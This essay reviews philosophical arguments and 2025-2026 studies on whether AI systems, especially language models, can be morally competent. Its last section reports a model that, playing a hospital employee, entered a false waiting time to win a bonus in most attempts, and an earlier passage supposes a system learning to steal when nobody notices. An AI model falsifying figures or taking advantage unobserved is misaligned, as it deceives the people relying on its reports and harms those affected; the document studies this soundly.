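In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two arguments against autonomous weapons, which would choose their own targets. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains the first. According to this argument, a robot would need step-by-step instructions that captured human moral judgment in order to match it. Writing them would require reducing moral judgment to an exhaustive list of principles, which several moral philosophers argue is impossible.

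The argument works against a robot that follows rules its designers wrote down, but nobody writes AlphaZero's judgments about chess positions, or a language model's answers, into the system as a list of principles. Semler accordingly treats the problem as one about how people program machines, which would not apply to a machine that could deliberate much as humans do. A trained network is still a set of instructions, but they specify how to combine numbers, and are no more a list of moral principles than a complete description of someone's brain would be. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects more broadly that the whole project of building ethics into machines rests on a mistaken view of what ethics is, an objection that better training methods would not answer.

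The second argument of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser applies even to a weapon that always chose correctly. They hold that it would still not act for the right reasons, because it could not have the attitudes needed to act for a reason. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would feel uneasy about sending him to fight. They regard the weapon's inability to act for the right reasons as a serious reason against using it, though other considerations could outweigh it.

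Semler replies that an agent takes a consideration as a reason if it recognises that the consideration counts for or against an act, and would have decided differently if the considerations had been different. Suppose a machine divides some money equally between two people, but would have given one of them less if it had learned that he had stolen from the other. On Semler's account, if the machine can recognise the theft as a moral consideration and weigh it against others, it is responding to a moral reason, whether or not it feels anything.

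We can test for this as with Ann's intuition, by checking whether a system's verdict on the carer changes only with the facts that matter. Purves and his colleagues could accept that a system passes this test and still deny that those facts are its reasons. But they would then no longer be disputing which verdicts it can reach or which facts those verdicts depend on.

### Learning ethics as a skill

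Peter Railton, who thinks that experience attunes people's moral intuitions, is more hopeful about machines. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020), he describes sensitivity to ethical concerns, as a first approximation, as a reliable ability to detect ethically relevant features of situations and respond to them appropriately. On this description, ethical sensitivity is a skill that a machine might acquire without feeling anything. In one of his *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics* (Railton, 2022), he asked whether the learning methods that had mastered strategic games might also succeed in cooperative games and in identifying moral issues.

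Cooperative games could give even a reasoning-only system something that looks like morality. If players meet repeatedly, those who take from their partners lose their partners' cooperation, so a system could learn to be trustworthy without reading a word about trust. But it would be trustworthy only when this paid. Suppose taking a partner's tokens gains a player 3 points, and a partner who notices stops cooperating, which costs the player 10. If the partner notices with probability p, the player can expect to gain

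3 − 10p

This is positive whenever p is below 0.3. For the forgetful patient p is 0, so the system would learn to take his money.

Railton's definition partly answers this, because taking the money would not be an appropriate response, however well it paid. To teach a machine appropriate responses, its designers would have to reward it for avoiding losses to others, including losses that nobody notices. That may well be possible, but the designers would have to recognise those losses and decide that they matter, so the machine would be learning from their values as well as from the game.

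### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

According to the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended in 2012, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a system could understand the world better than any human scientist and still have winning at chess as its only final goal. The thesis allows for exceptions, such as a system too simple to represent a complicated goal. Because the thesis is about what is possible, it does not tell us which goals a particular kind of training is likely to produce.

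Sparks cites Russell's comparison with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and regretted it when his food and his daughter did. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to cure cancer might give people tumours so that it could run more experiments. This would not be a mistake about medicine, and more intelligence would only make the machine better at running the experiments.

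The orthogonality thesis is about goals, while moral competence is about judgments. Whether a machine could have the judgments without the goals depends on whether moral judgments motivate by themselves. If they are beliefs that motivate only those who already want to do right, a machine could judge the carer correctly and still not mind stealing. Orthogonality would then be a reason not to rely on the machine's conduct, but it would not cast doubt on its judgments. But if Hume is right that moral judgments motivate people by themselves, a machine that did not care at all about theft would know only what other people call wrong.

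Hume's account fits the thesis best, because he thought reason alone could not give anyone an ultimate end. Haidt, Greene and Nichols can also accept it, since on their theories people's values do not come from general intelligence. May can too, because he allows that moral motivation may need feelings. Kant and Price cannot accept it as it stands, because on their view a fully rational agent could not understand that theft was wrong and remain completely unmoved.

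The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017) that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might turn out to be ethical. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A goal that was good for people would be too complicated to write down, so a superintelligence would have to learn complex final goals.
2. To learn such goals, it would have to reason about what its own goals should be and try to make them coherent.
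3. It would see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's.
4. Its reasoning could therefore come to include other agents' goals, and so be ethical.

Someone who saves for her old age already makes sacrifices for a person who will be very different from her, which makes the third step easier to accept. But the first step does not apply to a system whose training gave it a simple goal, such as a high score in mathematics. The fourth step is also weak, because a superintelligence could recognise that the boundary between agents is vague and still give no weight to the goals of those who are clearly not itself, just as people can tell noon from midnight without a sharp line between day and night. Petersen claims only that its reasoning *could* be ethical, which is compatible with Bostrom's view.

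All the accounts except the Kantian one predict that a system trained only to reason would become generally capable before it became morally competent. May agrees with the sentimentalists on this because the system would have no beliefs about people to reason from. A text-first system would acquire moral knowledge along with everything else it learned from human writing, so any gap between its general capability and its moral competence should appear mainly in unfamiliar cases and in what it does with its knowledge.

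It is less clear how that gap would change as the system practised reasoning. On Haidt's account, its justifications should improve faster than its verdicts, while on May's the verdicts should improve too, because the system would get better at working out intentions and consequences. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same unfamiliar cases before and after its reasoning training.

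## What language models show so far

The language models that researchers have tested on moral questions all learned from text written by people with feelings. If a model condemns the carer who took money from a forgetful patient, it may be drawing on those people's sentiments, so good answers don't refute sentimentalism. A model that answers badly might simply be reasoning badly, so its answers don't refute rationalism either.

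Most of these models have also been trained on values, but their moral information seems to originate before that training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to answer people. For each of five kinds of moral concern, a linear test on a base model's internal activity could partly identify language that people had labelled as expressing that concern. Later training changed these patterns but did not create them. The threshold for success was low (a score above 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5), and a model's internal activity can reflect that a text is about fairness even if the model cannot tell what is fair.

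### Imitation and competence

The main difficulty in testing these models is that a system that imitates moral judgments can give the same answers as one that makes them competently. Haas and colleagues (2026) call this the *facsimile problem*. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare moral judgment with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller. Likewise, a system that perfectly predicted what people say about beggars would reproduce people's contempt for them.

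A test is useful only if a competent system is more likely to pass it than an imitator. Suppose a competent system gets a well-known dilemma right 95% of the time and an imitator 90% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the system is competent by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the figures for an unfamiliar case were 85% and 40%, a correct answer would roughly double the odds. Researchers therefore learn most from new cases, cases that most people get wrong, and pairs of cases that differ in one fact. An imitator that passed every such test would be hard to tell from a competent system even in principle, because moral competence as defined here requires only that the right considerations produce the verdict.

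Older models did not come close to that. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, describes a study in which Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two questionnaires, one about abstract values and one about concrete wrongs. The models answered each questionnaire about as consistently as people do, but the values they endorsed explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their verdicts on concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

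### When the story mentions an emotion

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 short descriptions of debatable behaviour from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite each one twice, once with a positive emotion added and once with a negative one. For instance, someone buys a puppy from a breeder "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

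The researchers also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, in groups of four that differ by a few words. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. They counted a "flip" when adding an emotion made the unreasonable claims in a group score higher than the reasonable ones.

| Who rated | Shift with positive emotion | Shift with negative emotion | Flips (positive / negative) |
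|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| Four people (100 situations) | +0.20 | +0.25 | not tested |

The emotion in these stories is the narrator's, whereas in the human disgust experiments the person judging felt disgusted and the facts of the story stayed the same. Here the facts change slightly. If the carer says that she took the money with remorse, we learn something about her, and some of the rewritten sentences present the emotion as a motive ("out of anger"). Remorse, although negative, made the models more lenient, and relief tended to make them harsher. A sensible person might respond the same way, since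 remorse suggests that the narrator knows she did wrong. The flips are harder to defend because all four claims in a group received the same pair of emotions, which gave no reason to prefer the unreasonable claims.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the systematic shifts that models do, but they compared the models with only four people. When the narrator felt a negative emotion, one of the four became harsher by 0.26 points and another became more lenient by 0.85. The people's average shifts were about as large as GPT-5.1's, so the contrast with people is clear only for the smaller models. Those models' verdicts depended on emotional wording, much as one would expect if they roughly imitated human intuitions.

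### Steering a model towards disgust

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, came closer to the human experiments by trying to change the judge's state. In some tests they told the model in the prompt that it felt a certain emotion, and in others they altered its internal activity directly. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to disgust and push the model along it while it writes.

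The models then rated acts of cruelty, cheating and impurity, including those in Wheatley and Haidt's stories, for how wrong and how harmful they were. Disgust reliably made the models condemn the acts more, whichever method the researchers used. The acts a model rated as most harmful were still largely the ones it condemned most, so disgust does not seem to have replaced the assessment of harm.

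In people, incidental disgust has a very small effect on moral judgment and possibly none. If disgust reliably makes a model's moral judgments harsher, the model differs from people in this respect. It may be imitating the behavior psychologists once attributed to people, because their papers are in its training text. This is especially likely when the prompt names the emotion. In one example from Tak and colleagues, a model told to be afraid works out that a gamble is worth taking, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. When Tak and colleagues instead altered the model's internal activity, its reasoning took on an emotional tone.

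The second result shows that what a model has learned about disgust from text can influence its verdicts, though neither result shows that the model felt anything. According to sentimentalists, influencing verdicts is part of what affect does in people.

The experiments also tested whether reasoning protects a model from such influence. Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this "thinking" on or off. With thinking on, models made more consistent choices between gambles. But steering a model towards anger tended to make it assign more blame and punishment when thinking was on, while switching thinking off could weaken or reverse the effect. In the gambling tasks, steering only the reasoning changed the choices about as much as steering both the reasoning and the final answer. Emotion therefore seems to have influenced these models'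 answers largely through their reasoning, whereas in Greene's theory controlled thinking restrains emotion when someone approves of pushing the stranger.

### Harmless taboos

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on the kind of harmless taboo stories that Haidt used to produce moral dumbfounding. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people do. Their answers about how much an act would bother them predicted how wrong they rated it, but their answers about how harmful it was did not. Haidt and his colleagues had found the same pattern in people and took it as evidence that feeling drives moral judgment.

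Both ratings, including the one of how bothered the model would be, more likely reflect how people write about eating pets than anything the model feels. This is a problem for Haidt, because it means a system can produce the pattern without being bothered by anything, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of feeling in people. But a sentimentalist can reply that the models learned the pattern from people who *were* bothered, and the experiment can't settle this. It also doesn't show that the models were dumbfounded, which would have required them to keep their verdicts after running out of reasons.

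In a second experiment, GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often helped when asked to assist with them. It always refused in a comparison case where the person stated a malicious aim. The researchers treat this as a serious gap between judgment and action. I think that conclusion is hasty for acts that harm nobody, because a person might think it wrong to eat a dead pet and still tell a stranger how long to cook the meat.

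### Noticing which facts matter

Most moral tests present only the facts that matter, in words such as "steal" that already suggest a verdict. Kilov and colleagues suspected that this leaves the model much less to work out for itself. They asked six models and some members of the public the same questions about a set of short stories: which features matter morally, how much, why, what to conclude, and what else one would need to know. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs, but were not asked whether they agreed with the verdicts.

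The first experiment used 12 stories from published research. The second used 12 new ones, without loaded language and with irrelevant details mixed in. The researchers gave each model a score β relative to the human answers, from which one can work out how often assessors would prefer the model's answer:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The table shows the results of this formula for the first question (which features of the story matter morally). "No clear difference" means the score did not differ significantly from the human answers' score.

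| Model | Preferred to the human answer, published stories | Preferred to the human answer, new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the new stories, the models were still about as good as people at giving reasons for the features they had picked out and at reaching a conclusion. They were weaker at picking out the features and judging their importance. May's account would lead us to expect the first result, since someone with the relevant facts can infer the verdict. A sentimentalist might explain the weakness by saying that concern for the patient makes a hearer notice, among many details about the carer's day, that he trusted her. But someone could also learn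 what to notice through practice.

The experiment has several limitations. All six models are now old. The researchers compared the models' answers with the best of several human answers to each story, so the human standard was unusually high. The models might have done worse on the new stories because of the irrelevant details or because they had never seen the stories before. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which may mean that philosophers have no special moral skill or that the assessors could not recognise it.

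OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, but o1 did no better than GPT-4o on the first question in either experiment. A larger benchmark provides similar evidence. According to MINT Research, the lab of several members of Kilov's team, Chiu and colleagues wrote 1,000 moral scenarios in 2025 and scored models' reasoning against more than 23,000 criteria from experts. Models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. Their scores on scientific and mathematical reasoning did not predict how well they reasoned about the moral cases. If skill at mathematics carried over easily to morality, the scores should have been correlated. But models differ in too many ways for this to show what reasoning training does.

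### The reasons models give

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including Kohlberg's story of the man who steals a drug for his wife. They used another model to sort more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's stages. About half of human adults reason at the fourth stage, where people appeal to law and order, and only about a fifth at the fifth or sixth. The models gave fifth- or sixth-stage reasons in 86% of their answers. Even the smallest model did so most of the time, and neither the dilemma nor the wording of the prompt made much difference.

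Kasat and colleagues call this *moral ventriloquism*. They suggest that models have learned how advanced moral reasoning sounds without going through the development that produces it in people. This is plausible, because Kohlberg's dilemmas are in many textbooks, often with sample answers for each stage. But Kasat and colleagues go too far when they treat a model's uniform stage scores as a sign that it isn't reasoning about the individual dilemmas, since a philosopher who argued from principle about all six would also get uniform scores.

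Some models gave high-stage reasons but made choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. Kasat and colleagues infer that reasoning training reduces the mismatch. But those two models are also among the largest they tested, so size might explain their smaller mismatch. It is also doubtful that a choice can belong to a stage, since people at every stage can condemn the carer.

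The reasons a model gives may also depend on when it gives them. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway and colleagues (2025) classified the reasons models gave in trolley dilemmas. The reasons models wrote before choosing were more often deontological, while the explanations they gave afterwards appealed more often to consequences. This resembles Haidt's claim that people justify a verdict with reasons other than those that produced it. It fits less well with Greene's association between deliberation and utilitarian answers, although a written reason may not have determined the choice.

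### Before and after reasoning training

Nobody appears to have published a test of one model on the same unfamiliar moral cases before and after training that rewarded only correct mathematics and code. The closest experiments each change something else.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started from a model already trained in compassion for animals. The researchers trained one copy on examples of computer code and another on general instructions. The original model scored 58.0% on a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty. The code-trained copy scored higher overall and in 12 of the test's 16 areas, while the other copy scored lower. This is the most encouraging result for the view that practice at formal problems helps with moral ones. But the code-trained copy learned by imitating examples, not by earning rewards for correct solutions, and its initial compassion came from training on values.

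*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a small model that did go through reward-based training, but on moral argument itself, with the model scoring its own arguments. The training left it "decisive but pliable". The paper treats giving the same verdict when the options are reordered as consistency, and withstanding a user's slanted account of events as part of validity. A model could learn to give the same verdict on the carer whatever the order of the options, and still side with her whenever she is the one describing what happened.

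*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 tuned to follow instructions with versions tuned to reason. The gap between what the models said someone *should* do and what they predicted people *would* do differed between the two types, but not uniformly.

Other researchers have compared the same model with thinking switched off and on. Because the model has had reasoning training in both cases, this shows the effect of reasoning at the time of judgment, not the effect of the training. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios each, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and current policy questions. The models gave a yes-or-no verdict and named the ethical theory behind it. The second column shows roughly how many tokens (words or parts of words) each model wrote while thinking.

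| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdicts that changed | Named theories that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

In every model, thinking changed the named theory more often than the verdict. Haidt's account would predict this if models resemble people, since reasoning should affect justifications more than judgments. But the named theory was also less stable when the mode stayed the same. When Madur asked the same model the same question three times in one mode, the theory varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and the verdict in at most 7, so some of the difference in the table is probably noise. We can also conclude little from Claude's single changed verdict, because 33 tokens of thought is barely a sentence or two.

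Greene's theory predicts more utilitarian answers after thinking. Only DeepSeek shifted mainly in that direction in the theories it named, and no shift was larger than about five percentage points. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed, thinking raised agreement from 5.4 to 6.7 of the 10 pairs of models on average, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Thinking also made three of the five models less likely to change their verdict when only a detail such as someone's nationality or race changed. DeepSeek changed its verdict in three of ten sets of scenarios without thinking and in one of ten with it. A rationalist would welcome this greater consistency, though ten sets is a very small sample.

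Small average effects can hide large changes in a particular model. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models to allocate care between two patients. Thinking made little difference in most of the seven model families, but DeepSeek V4 Pro favoured one of the patients 32.8% of the time without thinking and 1.7% of the time with it. Whether thinking helps or hurts may also depend on its form. MINT Research reports that in a 2023 study by Ma and colleagues, asking models to reason step by step made them 4% less accurate on a test of moral scenarios, while asking them to imagine how things might have been different made them 9% to 16% more accurate.

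These experiments include models from 2026, but not the strongest ones now available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Madur ran the comparison in April.

### Whether models act on their judgments

A model might judge the carer correctly and still take the money itself. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this with 248 scenarios. In one, a hospital will receive a bonus if its average waiting time is below thirty minutes, but the true figure is thirty-eight. The model either plays Dana, who has to enter the figure and whose job depends on the bonus, or reads about Dana and is asked what she should do. The small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered that Dana should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

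In the scenarios that met the study's screening criteria, this model did something it had judged to be wrong about one time in five. It did so less often when the researchers removed the pressure from the story. Part of the gap between judgment and action may come from the method, since the model reasoned before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, it followed its judgment more often.

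The gap between judgment and action depended on how a model was trained. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had it too, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same underlying Llama model, showed no detectable gap. Ai2 also released OLMo-3 at successive stages of training, and the gap was already present after the model had learned from example answers. Later reinforcement learning changed it little. These stages allow a true before-and-after comparison, but only of whether the model's actions follow its judgments, not of whether those judgments are good.

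Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which following a written rule would harm someone who was not present. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards following the rule, even when it no longer protected anyone. Llama-3.1 more often chose to contact the person who could approve an exception. A model like OLMo-3 or GPT-OSS-20B might leave the patient's money alone because the agency forbids theft, but take it if the agency's rules required it.
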